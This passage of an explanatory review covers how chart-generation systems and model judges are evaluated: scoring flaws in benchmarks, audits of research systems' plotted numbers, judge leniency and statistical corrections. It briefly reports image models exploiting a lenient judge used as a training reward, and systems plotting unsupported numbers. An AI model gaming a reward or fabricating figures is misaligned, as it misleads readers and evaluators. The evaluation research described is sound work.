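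All the models predate the current generation, and the researchers set their reasoning effort to low where they could. The models also received the documents in a single prompt, without tools for searching them or reopening a page. Newer systems with such tools may score considerably higher.

### What happens with whole company filings

Adding the text around the relevant tables made little difference to the finance scores, but supplying whole filings lowered the source score from 0.39 to 0.17 and the calculation score from 0.25 to 0.14.

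The average conceals two very different results:

| Model | Source score, relevant tables | Source score, whole filings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Tang, Dong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. Irrelevant tables and notes make the right values harder to find, and some filings are too long for some models. The researchers cut overlong inputs to 80 per cent of what the model could accept, which may have removed tables that the chart needed. The Gemini models, which accept unusually long inputs, lost little. This suggests that much of the average fall is due to missing text, though the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. A checker would want to know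 which one applied, because the remedy for a missing page is to search the document first, while the remedy for a wrongly chosen row is to check the values themselves.

The test with whole filings used only 50 of the 290 finance requests because such long inputs are expensive to process. At least one of its results must be wrong. GLM-4.7 has a visual score of 0.32, but its programs produced a picture for only 22 per cent of the tasks. Since a missing picture scores 0, the visual score can't exceed 0.22. Correcting this would lower the average visual score from 0.27 to 0.26 or less.

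The low source score for the Ecosystem reports may also have a technical cause. The researchers shrank the pages, combined up to eight of them in one compressed image and left out the end of reports that exceeded a limit. This processing may have made small print in dense tables unreadable.

### A right number on the wrong bar

To compute the source and calculation scores, the scoring program collects all the numbers in each list without their labels and pairs those that match. If the experts' list for the wind-power chart is 80, 60, 45, 30 and 15, a model that swaps B's 60 and C's 45 still gets an F1 of 1 because its list has the same five numbers.

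Tang, Dong and colleagues chose this method because models organise and name their data in many different ways, and a stricter program might mark down a correct list for its format. They describe the scores as approximate and rely on the visual questions to catch values in the wrong place. A question such as "Is B's bar taller than C's?" would reveal a swap between B and C. But a chart with 20 bars has 190 pairs to compare, and each chart gets only two or three questions about trends, order and grouping, so the questions could miss a swap.

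However, the scoring is very strict about rounding and units. Two numbers match only if they differ by no more than 0.01 per cent, so 45.01 doesn't count as 45. If A grew from 75 to 80, its growth was 6.667 per cent, and a model gets no credit for rounding this to 6.7 or writing it as 0.06667. It also gets no credit for giving a company's revenue in dollars when the experts used millions. A model's score can therefore be too high if it mixes up its labels and too low if it rounds, and you have to look at individual lists to tell which effect is larger.

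A practical checker should match each number together with its country, year and unit, as the scoring formula introduced with DePlot matches numbers together with their row and column names. The checker can then use a looser tolerance, because a number that is close by coincidence will usually have the wrong label.

### When the calculated values look better than their sources

In the Ecosystem tasks, all eight models score higher on calculated values than on source values, with averages of 0.28 and 0.15. Calculated values should normally score lower, because any mistake in the source values carries over into them.

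One likely reason is the length of the lists. The median Ecosystem task has 400 pieces of evidence, far more than most charts can show. Suppose the experts list 400 source values and the chart needs 20 calculated ones. A model that records only the 40 source values it uses has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, for a source score of 0.18. If it gets all 20 results right, its calculation score is 1. The source score is low because the record of the evidence is incomplete, even though the chart is correct.

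A market report may print a growth rate or rank that experts calculated from other figures. A model can copy that result without extracting any of those figures.

Finally, some calculated numbers agree by chance. About a tenth of the Ecosystem requests concern gaps between rankings. If a task asks for the ranks of ten cities, every ranking, correct or not, contains the numbers 1 to 10. The scoring program ignores labels, so it gives them all full marks.

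The calculation score can be low because the source values were wrong, or high because the model skipped the calculation, so it doesn't show how well a model calculates. A fairer test would give every model the correct source values and look only at the results. Tang, Dong and colleagues isolated the drawing stage in this way when they compared charts drawn with Python and HTML. To check a single chart, anyone can replace the extracted values in the saved script with correct ones, run it again and see whether the formula is correct.

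### Numbers from the open web

Experts can list the right answers in advance when the source is a known document, but not when a system searches the web, because nobody knows beforehand which pages it will find or what it will plot. Deep research systems work this way, running a series of searches, reading the results and writing a long report, often with charts.

In *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research* (October 2026), Yue, Guo and colleagues start from the finished charts. They had research systems write reports on 100 topics taken from organisations such as the Pew Research Center and Our World in Data, then used GPT-5.4 to read the numbers from each chart and check them one at a time.

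A number passes if it is within 10 per cent of a source's value for the same measure, unit, entity (what the number describes, such as a country or a company) and period. The auditor first checks the source that came with the chart. If that source doesn't confirm or contradict the number, the auditor searches the web. Each number gets one of five outcomes: correct or wrong according to the given source, correct or wrong according to a source found by searching, or not found.

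The audit's tolerance is a thousand times wider than DeepChart's. For a value of 45, it allows an error of up to 4.5, compared with 0.0045 in DeepChart. Some allowance is sensible, since websites round their figures and GPT-5.4 reads the numbers from a picture. But 10 per cent is too much for some subjects. If a party won 48 per cent of the vote and a chart shows 52, the number passes, even though it turns a minority into a majority.

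### Auditing the invented source note

Suppose now that the countries in the faulty wind-power chart are real, and that the user supplied no values and asked the system to find them. Whether the report named in the chart's source note exists affects the outcomes:

| Number | Evidence on the web | If the report exists and covers A and B | If the auditor cannot open the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80 | The report and the statistics office give 80 | Correct, given source | Correct, search |
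| B: 60 | The report and the statistics office give 50 | Wrong, given source | Wrong, search |
| C: 45 | One page gives 45, as a target for 2030 | Not found | Not found |
| D: 39 | The statistics office gives 30 | Wrong, search | Wrong, search |

The number for A is right in both cases, so a correct value can have an invented reference. A false value can also have a real reference, as with B. For C, the auditor found the right digits for the wrong period, so it has to check more than the value.

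None of the five outcomes is specific to invented sources. The audit records separately whether each chart came with a source and whether that source was accessible and relevant. A genuine report behind a broken link fails this test just as a report that never existed does.

The audit also misses that E is absent, because E has no number to check. If GPT-5.4 reads only the label on C's bar, the audit misses the error in the bar too.

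### Six research systems

Three of the systems in the audit specialise in reports with charts. One is Multimodal DeepResearcher (MMDR). Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CogGen*, describe another, which compares the values in its charts with the evidence it has collected. The third comes from Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *TVIR*, and compares sources with one another before it draws. The other three are general research systems: EvoScientist, OpenAI Deep Research and Perplexity Deep Research. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all the numbers in each system's charts:

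| System | Correct, given source | Wrong, given source | Correct, search | Wrong, search | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 60.7 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 21.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 31.2 |
| TVIR | 32.0 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 44.8 |
| EvoScientist | 28.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 20.2 | 49.6 |
| MMDR | 8.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 76.8 |
| CogGen | 5.6 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 81.0 |

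Yue and colleagues ran the last four systems themselves, using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. OpenAI's and Perplexity's systems ran on those companies' own models. The commercial systems may therefore lead because of better models, better search or better design. The figures for the other four show how they performed with an old model, and none of the figures show how often a research system built on a late-2026 model would plot an unsupported number.

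A link to a relevant source is weak evidence that a chart's numbers are correct. Every TVIR chart came with a source, and 98 per cent of these sources were accessible and relevant, but they confirmed only 32 per cent of the numbers.

CogGen, by contrast, gave a source for only 26 per cent of its charts, which limits how many of its numbers a given source could confirm. EvoScientist gave one for 52 per cent. If EvoScientist's numbers were spread evenly across its charts, the given source confirmed about 55 per cent of the numbers that had one, close to Perplexity's result. The same calculation for CogGen gives only about 21 per cent, so missing sources explain just part of its low score. Missing sources also help to explain why the given sources contradict so few of either system's numbers.

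The percentages also don't reflect how many numbers a chart contains. On average, the auditor confirmed 2.7 of the roughly four numbers in each OpenAI chart and 4.2 of the roughly 14 in each EvoScientist chart. An EvoScientist chart therefore gives a reader more correct numbers, but also about ten that are wrong or that the auditor could not trace.

The results also depend on GPT-5.4, which read the charts, assessed the sources and decided the outcomes. Three volunteers compared pairs of reports on 20 of the topics and said which they preferred for numerical accuracy. Their votes compare whole reports and don't measure how often GPT-5.4 misread a label or overlooked a table on a page it had opened.

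### "Not found" does not mean "false"

For four of the six systems, "not found" is the most common outcome. It covers numbers that the system made up, but it can also include true ones. The source may be behind a paywall, in a scanned document or in a database that a search engine doesn't index. The page may have changed since the system read it. The system may also have calculated the number correctly from two published figures. If a chart shows B's growth as 20 per cent, but the web has only the original figures, 50 and 60, a search for the growth rate may find nothing.

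The outcomes therefore set limits on accuracy without fixing it. If none of the untraced numbers is true, the share of correct numbers is the sum of the two "correct" columns. If all of them are true, it is 100 minus the two "wrong" columns:

| System | Lowest possible share correct (%) | Highest possible share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 63 | 85 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 59 | 90 |
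| TVIR | 37 | 82 |
| EvoScientist | 29 | 79 |
| MMDR | 10 | 87 |
| CogGen | 9 | 90 |

These limits assume that the auditor's other verdicts are right. The upper limits are very unlikely to be close to the truth, because 58 per cent of the MMDR numbers that the auditor could compare with something were wrong, and there is no reason to expect the untraced numbers to be more accurate. Still, the audit measures how well each system's numbers can be traced. It ranks the systems by truth only if untraced numbers are about equally likely to be false in all of them.

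How a checker should treat such a number depends on the purpose of the check. An editor deciding whether to publish a chart can reasonably remove any number without a source, because whoever makes a claim should be able to support it. But a fact-checker who calls a published number false needs a source that contradicts it. The audit includes a contradicting source for B, where the statistics office gives 50, but not for C.

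### Counting contradictions instead

Ma and colleagues use a different score for their own tests. A judge, GPT-5.2, compares each chart with its cited sources and counts the contradictions. A chart starts with 10 points and loses one for each contradiction, down to a minimum of 1. A chart without a usable reference gets 0, and so does a report without charts. They scale the average to 100.

A missing reference lowers this score more than any number of errors. A chart that contradicts its source nine times still gets 1 point, while a correct chart without a reference gets none. The score also doesn't depend on how many numbers the chart contains, so one contradiction lowers it by the same amount whether the chart has two numbers or 50. A number that isn't in the source may not contradict anything. If a cited report covers only A, and the chart shows A correctly along with three invented values,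 a strict count of contradictions would give the chart full marks. The audit by Yue and colleagues would confirm only A from that source and search for the other three values.

Perplexity's system scored only 8 out of 100 in Ma and colleagues' test, but the audit confirmed 56 per cent of its numbers from the given source. A report in which every chart has a usable reference gets at least 10 on the scaled score, so an average of 8 means that some reports had charts without one or had no charts. In the audit, all of Perplexity's charts came with a source. Ma and colleagues collected their reports through the website, while Yue and colleagues used the programming interface, which may have handled charts and references differently. In Ma and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet with web search scored 67 and Manus scored 56. TVIR scored 77 to 79, with newer models than the GPT-4.1 it used in the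 audit.

### Correcting or removing charts afterwards

After a system draws a chart, it can check every number against the evidence and correct the mistakes. Tian and colleagues did this with CogGen, which draws its charts with a plotting program, so a checker can compare each plotted value with the values that the system found on the web. They report that this reduced what they call the "chart data hallucination rate" from 67 to 28 per cent.

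Yue and colleagues built a similar check into their pipeline and tried it on 20 reports. The share of numbers supported by the evidence rose only from 11.1 to 19.2 per cent. The model is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies, because both used GPT-4.1. The researchers may have counted different things, since Yue and colleagues required the evidence assigned to each chart to support every number in it. The amount of evidence also matters, and Yue and colleagues limited the initial research to two rounds of three searches with three results each, or 18 pages at most.

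Tian and colleagues found that how a system reads those pages also matters a lot. When CogGen used short extracts from search results instead of summaries of full pages, the share of claims in its text that human annotators could support fell from 76 to 50 per cent. The quality score for its reports hardly changed, so the large drop in factual reliability could not have been detected from that score.

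Checking a chart after it is drawn can't make up for a plan that needs more data than the system found. Suppose a system plans to plot wind power in five countries for each of the past ten years, but finds figures for only three of the countries, in a single year. The chart needs 50 numbers, and only three have sources. The checker can correct any of those three that the system copied wrongly, but it has no source for the other 47.

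Yue and colleagues calculated that a perfect filter, keeping a chart only when every number in it could be traced to the evidence, would cut the number of charts per report from 6.00 to 1.45. Such a filter also favours charts with few numbers. The surviving charts made up 24 per cent of all charts but contained at most 19 per cent of the numbers, because only that share had support.

Yue and colleagues regard this loss as too high and propose FECA, a system that changes a chart's plan to suit the evidence it finds. Their own ratings, however, make the filter look more acceptable. A language model's score for how well the charts served the report fell from 2.82 to 1.73 out of 5, but its score for the whole report fell only from 3.09 to 2.91. For a reader who intends to rely on the numbers, one or two supported charts are more useful than six in which most of the numbers have no support.

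## Testing the checker

Most of the scores reported so far come from a model acting as judge. If the judge misses errors, the image models it grades look better than they are. Researchers usually test a judge by having people answer the same questions about the same graphics, then comparing the answers. The result depends heavily on whether they compare single answers or averages.

### Averages and single answers

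A judge that passes 85 per cent of correct items and 20 per cent of incorrect ones would get 18 per cent of all questions wrong, given the pass rates of the ten image models in IGenBench. The correlation between its single answers and the truth would be 0.64. If the judge's answers and the true answers were each averaged over groups of 25 questions, with each group about one image model's pictures and many groups for each of the ten models, the correlation between the two sets of averages would be about 0.91.

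Averaging raises the correlation in the second case without making the judge any better. The image models' pass rates range from 0.10 to 0.90, so even a crude judge can tell the worst models from the best. Within a set of 25, the judge's errors in opposite directions also partly cancel. If each set instead mixed questions about all ten models at random, averaging would not raise the correlation at all.

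Correlation is also unaffected by constant shifts, so a judge that scored every model ten points too high would still correlate perfectly with the truth. High correlation on average scores is therefore good evidence that a judge can rank image models, but not that it can decide whether a particular chart is fit to publish.

### How the IGenBench judge compares with people

Tang and colleagues had three computer science undergraduates answer the same yes/no questions as the judge, with much the same strict instructions. The researchers then drew 100 sets of 25 items, each from an image model's results, and compared the judge's average with the students' on each set. The correlation was 0.90 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

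Of the 12 judges they tested this way, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 0.8, the level they regard as strong. GLM-4.5V reached 0.75 and GPT-5-mini 0.70, while some open models scored below 0.5. Picking the best of 12 judges and quoting its score from the same test slightly overstates how good it is, but its lead is large enough that this hardly matters.

The rate of disagreement on single questions is more useful to someone checking a chart:

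| Type of question | Judge and students disagreed |
|---|---|
| Encoding | 12.12% |
| Title and subtitle | 2.50% |
| Completeness | 2.50% |
| Ordering | 0.00% |

Encoding had the highest disagreement rate of the ten types, so this judge is clearly better than the invented one above. Most of these disagreements were errors that the judge missed. Encoding questions should catch the error in the wind-power chart, where the bar for country C is 20 per cent too tall.

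These percentages probably come from small samples. Four disagreements in 33 questions would give 12.12 per cent, and one in 40 would give 2.50. If those were the actual counts, the true rate could be between about 3 and 28 per cent for encoding, and as high as 13 per cent for titles. The pattern is plausible, since judging proportions is harder than reading a title, but the exact gap is uncertain.

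A disagreement rate also understates the share of errors the judge misses, because it counts all the questions, including those about correct items. The ten image models failed about three quarters of the encoding questions. If 24 of 33 items were wrong and the judge passed four of those 24, it missed 17 per cent of the errors. The share missed could be higher for a good image model, whose remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

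### Three judges, similar rankings

A Google model graded Google's image models in IGenBench, which raises the question of favouritism. Tang and colleagues therefore had the three best judges, from three companies, grade the same pictures for 30 of the requests, with 2,780 questions in all. These are the question-level accuracies for six of the ten image models:

| Image model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-4.5V | GPT-5-mini |
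|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Nano Banana | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.95 between any two judges, but their scores differed. Nano Banana got 0.42 from one judge and 0.63 from another for the same pictures. Scores from different judges therefore can't be combined in one ranking, and a model that gains ten points after a change of judge may not have improved.

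Tang and colleagues point out that Gemini gave Google's two image models lower scores than the other judges did. That is weak evidence against favouritism, because Gemini scored all ten models lower than the other judges did. The rankings in the middle of the table are better evidence. Gemini ranked OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 above Google's Nano Banana, while the other two judges, including OpenAI's own, ranked Nano Banana higher.

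### Choosing the better chart and rejecting the flawed one

A judge can compare two charts or decide whether a single chart is acceptable. *CHARTJUDGEBENCH* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on both tasks in September, using charts drawn by plotting programs.

For the comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro altered the code of 809 good charts to give each new version one flaw. Five experts discarded ambiguous cases and those with several flaws, leaving 1,003 of 5,180 pairs. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and scored only if it chose the better chart both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and always choosing the first chart would score 0. DeepSeek-VL chose the first chart 99.9 per cent of the time and scored 0.2 per cent.

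For the second task, the judge had to accept or reject 315 attempts to reproduce a chart and 335 attempts to edit one. These were mostly real outputs with natural errors, and experts had labelled about half of them acceptable. The table gives results for six of the judges, in per cent:

| Judge | Pairs right in both orders | Good reproductions accepted | Flawed reproductions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
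| Gemini 3 Pro | 95 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 | 65 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69 | 62 | 19 |
| Seed1.6-VL | 65 | 57 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 72 | 44 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 8 | 98 | 91 |

Gemini 3 Pro almost always recognised the better of two charts, but it accepted 42 per cent of the flawed reproductions, even though it could compare them with the original. GPT-5.2 accepted far fewer flawed charts but rejected a third of the good ones. The models' overall accuracy was 76 and 74 per cent, so this difference is not visible from accuracy alone. An editor who wants to keep errors out of print would prefer GPT-5.2, while one with few people to recheck rejected charts might prefer Gemini.

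Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage in the comparisons because it had created the flaws. The comparisons also provide little evidence of how well models catch wrong values, since none of the seven kinds of flaw is a bar of the wrong height. Five concern colours, style, proportions, overlapping text and the placement of parts. The other two are an axis that cuts off the top of the data and a data series that is missing from the plot but still listed in the legend.

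LLaVA-Critic-R1, which was trained as a critic, accepted 72 per cent of the edited charts, compared with 49 per cent for the model it was built from. Such leniency is a particular concern when a judge supplies the reward in training, because an image model can learn to exploit it. Asking a judge up to nine times and taking the majority verdict helped GPT-5.2 with edited charts and Gemini 3 Pro with reproductions, but most open models gained little or got slightly worse.

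At least one row of the published results is wrong. The five numbers for Qwen2-VL-72B on reproduction are identical to its scores for five chart types in another table, so someone evidently copied them into the wrong place. The judges are also about a year old, and newer ones may well be more accurate.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct an average score. Let *t* be the share of correct items that the judge passes, *f* the share of wrong items that it passes, and θ the true share of correct items. The judge then passes

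observed = *t* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is the standard way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in this form for language-model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires *t* to be larger than *f*, so the judge must do better than chance.

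With invented rates of *t* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.40, the correction has these effects:

| Observed score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 |

A lenient judge raises the scores of weak image models most, which makes the differences between models look smaller. After correction, the 20-point gap between the first two rows becomes 34 points. The correction can also raise a score. With Gemini 3 Pro's rates for reproductions, 0.94 and 0.42, an observed 0.90 becomes 0.93, because that judge also fails some good charts. With GPT-5.2's rates, the result would be 1.52. An impossible score like this is a sign that the rates come from a different kind of task and don't apply.

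To estimate *t* and *f*, people have to label some of the items that the judge has graded. Suppose they find 20 wrong items, and the judge passed eight of them. The estimate of *f* is 0.40, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.64, and an observed score of 0.90 could then correspond to a true score anywhere from 0.89 down to 0.74. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval along with the corrected score, and a way to allocate the labels that shortens the interval. A good image model produces few wrong items, so people have to label many items to find enough of them. If 85 per cent of the items are right, finding 20 wrong ones takes about 133 labels.

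*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close together. When *t* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.40, an error of one point in the observed score becomes 1.7 points in the corrected one. For LLaVA-Critic-R1, which accepted 98 per cent of good reproductions and 91 per cent of flawed ones, it becomes about 13 points, which is too large for the corrected score to be useful.

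Using the same *t* and *f* for several image models also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. The three judges in IGenBench allow a rough test. If every judge had constant error rates, each one's scores would be a straight-line function of the true scores, and therefore of the other judges' scores. Gemini gave Qwen-Image 0.33, and a line through the top and bottom of the table above predicts a score of about 0.35 from GLM-4.5V, but GLM-4.5V gave it 0.51. At least one of the two judges must therefore have error rates that vary between image models. Perhaps the errors of middling models are easier to overlook than the garbled pictures from the models at the bottom.

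A safer method is to have people label some results from every image model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator called PPI++ that combines these labels with the judge's results. It starts with the average of the human labels, then adjusts it using the judge's average on all the items minus its average on the labelled ones. Suppose people pass 84 of 100 labelled items, and the judge passes 91 of the same 100 and 90 per cent of all the items. In the simplest version, the estimate is 0.84 + (0.90 − 0.91) = 0.83. The full version multiplies the adjustment by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

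Both methods correct averages, not individual verdicts. The share of flawless graphics needs a separate correction, because leniency distorts it much more than it distorts question-level accuracy. Suppose 100 graphics have nine questions each, and 40 are flawless while 60 have exactly one fault. A judge that passes 99% of correct items and 40% of faulty ones would put question-level accuracy at 0.95 instead of 0.93. It would also pass about 59 graphics as flawless, 22 of which would contain an error.

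### Ratings on a scale

Some judges give scores instead of yes/no answers. *VISJUDGE-BENCH* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,090 charts and dashboards collected from the web. A pool of 603 crowdworkers rated them from 1 to 5 on six aspects, such as readability, colour and data fidelity, with three workers per chart. Three experts then reviewed every result. Twelve models rated a test set of 648 of the charts.

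The correlation between GPT-5's marks and human marks was 0.43 overall, but only 0.26 for data fidelity and practically zero for data fidelity on dashboards. Most models gave marks that were too high. The average human mark was 3.13, compared with 3.36 for GPT-5 and 3.87 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some charts with axes and a frame but no data still got high marks for fidelity.

GPT-5's overall mark was off by 0.55 on average on a five-point scale. This is only slightly better than giving every chart 3.13, which would be off by about 0.57 because human marks vary little (their standard deviation is 0.72). Individual crowdworkers differed from the experts' marks by 0.55 to 0.59, even though the experts had kept the workers' original ratings for most charts. Much of the gap between models and experts may therefore reflect how hard it is for anyone to rate a chart's quality numerically.

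Xie and colleagues also trained a small open model on the human marks. Its correlation was 0.69 overall and 0.57 for data fidelity, so training on a particular scale helps a lot. They also had the untrained and trained versions comment on draft charts so that another model could improve them. Comments from the untrained version lowered the quality score by 2.4 points on average, and comments from the trained version raised it by 6.1.

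The source data for charts from the web were usually missing, so people and models could judge "data fidelity" only by looking for visible distortions, such as a cut-off axis. This means a chart could get full marks for data fidelity despite a hidden error.

The results in *CHARTANNO* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) look much better. This benchmark tests whether models can add explanatory notes, arrows and highlights to existing charts. GPT-5.4 scores the additions from 1 to 5 on how well they convey the intended meaning and how well they are designed. The researchers chose it as the judge after a pilot with 90 outputs, in which its scores correlated with their own at 0.87, compared with 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

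Three visualisation researchers from outside the project then rated 600 new outputs, half from a strong model and half from two weaker ones. Their ratings had a rank correlation with GPT-5.4's of 0.82 for meaning, 0.84 for design and 0.86 overall. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between averages, because it compares ratings of individual outputs. Mixing strong and weak models can also inflate this correlation, but Chen and colleagues report that the correlations were also high within each group.

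GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same marks when it graded the outputs again, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.95, so its marks are repeatable but not necessarily right. Each human rater spent about three and a half hours on the 600 outputs, or about 21 seconds per output. That may be enough time to judge whether a note is clear and well placed, but it is hardly enough to check the values in it.

As well as the judge, Chen and colleagues use a program that compares the shapes and values in the finished chart with those in the original, to check whether the model damaged the chart while adding notes. With the least detailed instructions, Gemini 3 Flash left the original intact in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the damage was to the proportions of the figure. The judge's marks for meaning hardly differed between the two models, at 3.59 and 3.69.

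### How well people notice errors

All these comparisons treat human answers as correct, but people also overlook errors in charts. *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation* (2022) reports why some readers of news-style stories failed to notice that the charts were misleading. Inattention accounted for 45 per cent of the reasons they gave. In a story about obesity whose chart had a cut-off axis, one reader compared the heights of the bars without looking at the values printed on them. Others trusted the text too much or misread the chart.

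People busy with a task can miss even something absurd. *Jurassic Mark* (2021), an experiment on attention, showed people plots in which the points formed a dinosaur.

When participants also had to work on a question with a right answer, 14 of 15 missed the dinosaur with one second to look, and 11 of 18 missed it with two and a half seconds. Without such a question, 5 of 20 missed it with one second to look and 2 of 19 with two and a half. The groups were small, and noticing a dinosaur is different from noticing a wrong value. But graders of infographics also work through specific questions, so someone who is checking a title may not notice that a bar is too tall.

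Neither study measured how often people notice a wrong value, so the accuracy of the benchmarks' human labels is uncertain. This matters most where people and models find the same things difficult. Suppose that 100 bars have the wrong height and the judge passes 40 of them. If the human graders overlook 30 of those 40, they will record only 70 wrong bars, of which the judge passed ten. The judge will then appear to miss 14 per cent of the errors when it really misses 40 per cent.

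### Planting errors

Planted errors avoid this problem, because whoever plants them knows what is wrong. *Automated Visualization Makeovers with LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with 72 charts covering 12 types of design error. Six charts per type are enough to try the method but too few to measure a judge's detection rate. A judge that found five errors out of six could have a true rate anywhere from 36 to almost 100 per cent.

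The first step is to collect charts that are known to be right. For code-rendered charts, a short program can then produce flawed copies by changing one thing at a time, such as a label, the height of a bar or the start of an axis. For pictures from a text-to-image model, someone has to edit the pixels, preferably in pictures that a person has already checked with a ruler or a measuring tool. Planting errors of several sizes, such as bars that are 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent too tall, helps show how large an error must be before the judge detects it. If a model plants the errors, people should check them, since Wu and colleagues kept fewer than one in five of their altered pairs.

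The judge then gets the flawed charts mixed with unaltered ones, and answers the same questions as in normal use. The unaltered charts give *t*, and the flawed ones give a separate *f* for each type of error. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Planted error | Flawed graphics passed, out of 50 | What to do about this type |
|---|---|---|
| Title misspelt | 2 | Keep the judge |
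| Country E missing | 1 | Keep the judge |
| D's label reads 39 instead of 30 | 4 | Read out the labels and compare them by program |
| C's bar 20 per cent too tall | 20 | Measure the bar by program, or take its value from the plotting code |
| One arrow reversed in a water-cycle diagram | 15 | Ask someone who knows the subject |
| Invented source note | 48 | Add a question about sources, and search for the report |

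Testing 50 graphics per type still leaves some uncertainty. If the judge misses none of 50 errors, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. If it misses 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 26 to 55 per cent. These estimates are precise enough to decide which types the judge should not check, but often not to correct a score to within a point or two.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to see than natural ones. Wu and colleagues found two or more types of error in 77 per cent of 159 flawed model-generated charts. A judge that overlooks a wrong bar may still reject such a chart because of its overlapping text. To check how the judge performs in practice, a person can carefully measure a random sample of the items it passed. With *t* = 0.99, *f* = 0.40 and an observed score of 0.90, about 7 in every 100 passed items should be wrong. If the person finds many more,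 the planted errors were too easy to spot. The test needs repeating when the judge's provider releases a new version, because *t* and *f* apply only to one model, one set of instructions and one kind of graphic.

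## Finding the evidence before drawing

A judge can identify charts that an editor should reject, but it can't supply the correct figures. If a user asks for a chart of wind power in countries A to E without giving any values, the system needs to find them before it draws. An image model will draw the chart even without them. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train image models to produce a picture every time, so a model has no way to indicate that it lacks the facts.

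Grounding means tying each claim in a graphic to evidence that supports it. Doing this before drawing can prevent errors that a checker would otherwise have to catch.

### What a longer prompt adds

Prompt enhancement can give an image model a very good description of the layout, colours and lettering, but any facts it adds come from what the language model expanding the request learned in training. If that language model makes up a figure of 60 gigawatts for B's wind power, the image model will print it clearly.

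Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation*, measured how much such expansion helps. They wrote 514 requests about subjects such as animals, sports, landmarks and products, with 4,093 true/false questions about the facts each picture should show. Three image models drew every request, with different amounts of help. GPT-5 graded the pictures, and the table gives the percentage of questions passed:

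| What the image model receives | GPT-Image-1 | Nano Banana | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 32.1 | 34.6 | 19.0 |
| The request expanded by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.5 | 34.9 | 28.1 |
| The request expanded by GPT-5 | 40.4 | 41.4 | 31.5 |
| Evidence that GPT-5 found on the web | 50.1 | 51.4 | 39.7 |
| Evidence chosen by people | 80.8 | 81.8 | 74.5 |

When Qwen2.5-VL-72B expanded the prompts, the scores of two of the image models rose by less than half a point. GPT-5's longer prompts helped more, presumably because GPT-5 can supply more facts. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B could search the web, the scores rose to 40.5, 41.6 and 36.1, so a weaker model with a search engine did at least as well as GPT-5 without one.

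The researchers discarded requests that models could already draw correctly from memory. This lowers the numbers in the first three rows, so search would help less with everyday requests than it does in the table.

### From a request to a specification

Grounding a picture takes four steps. For the wind-power chart, the system first works out what it needs to look up, which is five values, their year and their unit. Second, it searches for text that gives the values and, if the design calls for a particular turbine, for photographs of that turbine. Third, it reduces the results, possibly dozens of pages, to a specification, a short description of what the picture must show. Finally, the image model or plotting program draws from the specification. If the system also records which page each value came from, as Li and colleagues do for every text item in InfoAgent, a checker can go straight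 to that page.

The first step matters because needless searches can do harm. Wang and colleagues compared three search policies on requests of three kinds. These are the scores out of 100 for Qwen-Image-2:

| What the request needs | No search | Search for every possible gap | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside knowledge | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Reference pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
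| Facts from text | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

The last group includes scientific infographics. Searching for everything helped with the second and third groups but lowered the score by ten points where the model could already manage without searching. Sometimes a poor reference picture led the model to get details wrong that it would otherwise have drawn correctly. In other cases the model copied far more of the reference than necessary, such as the background or layout.

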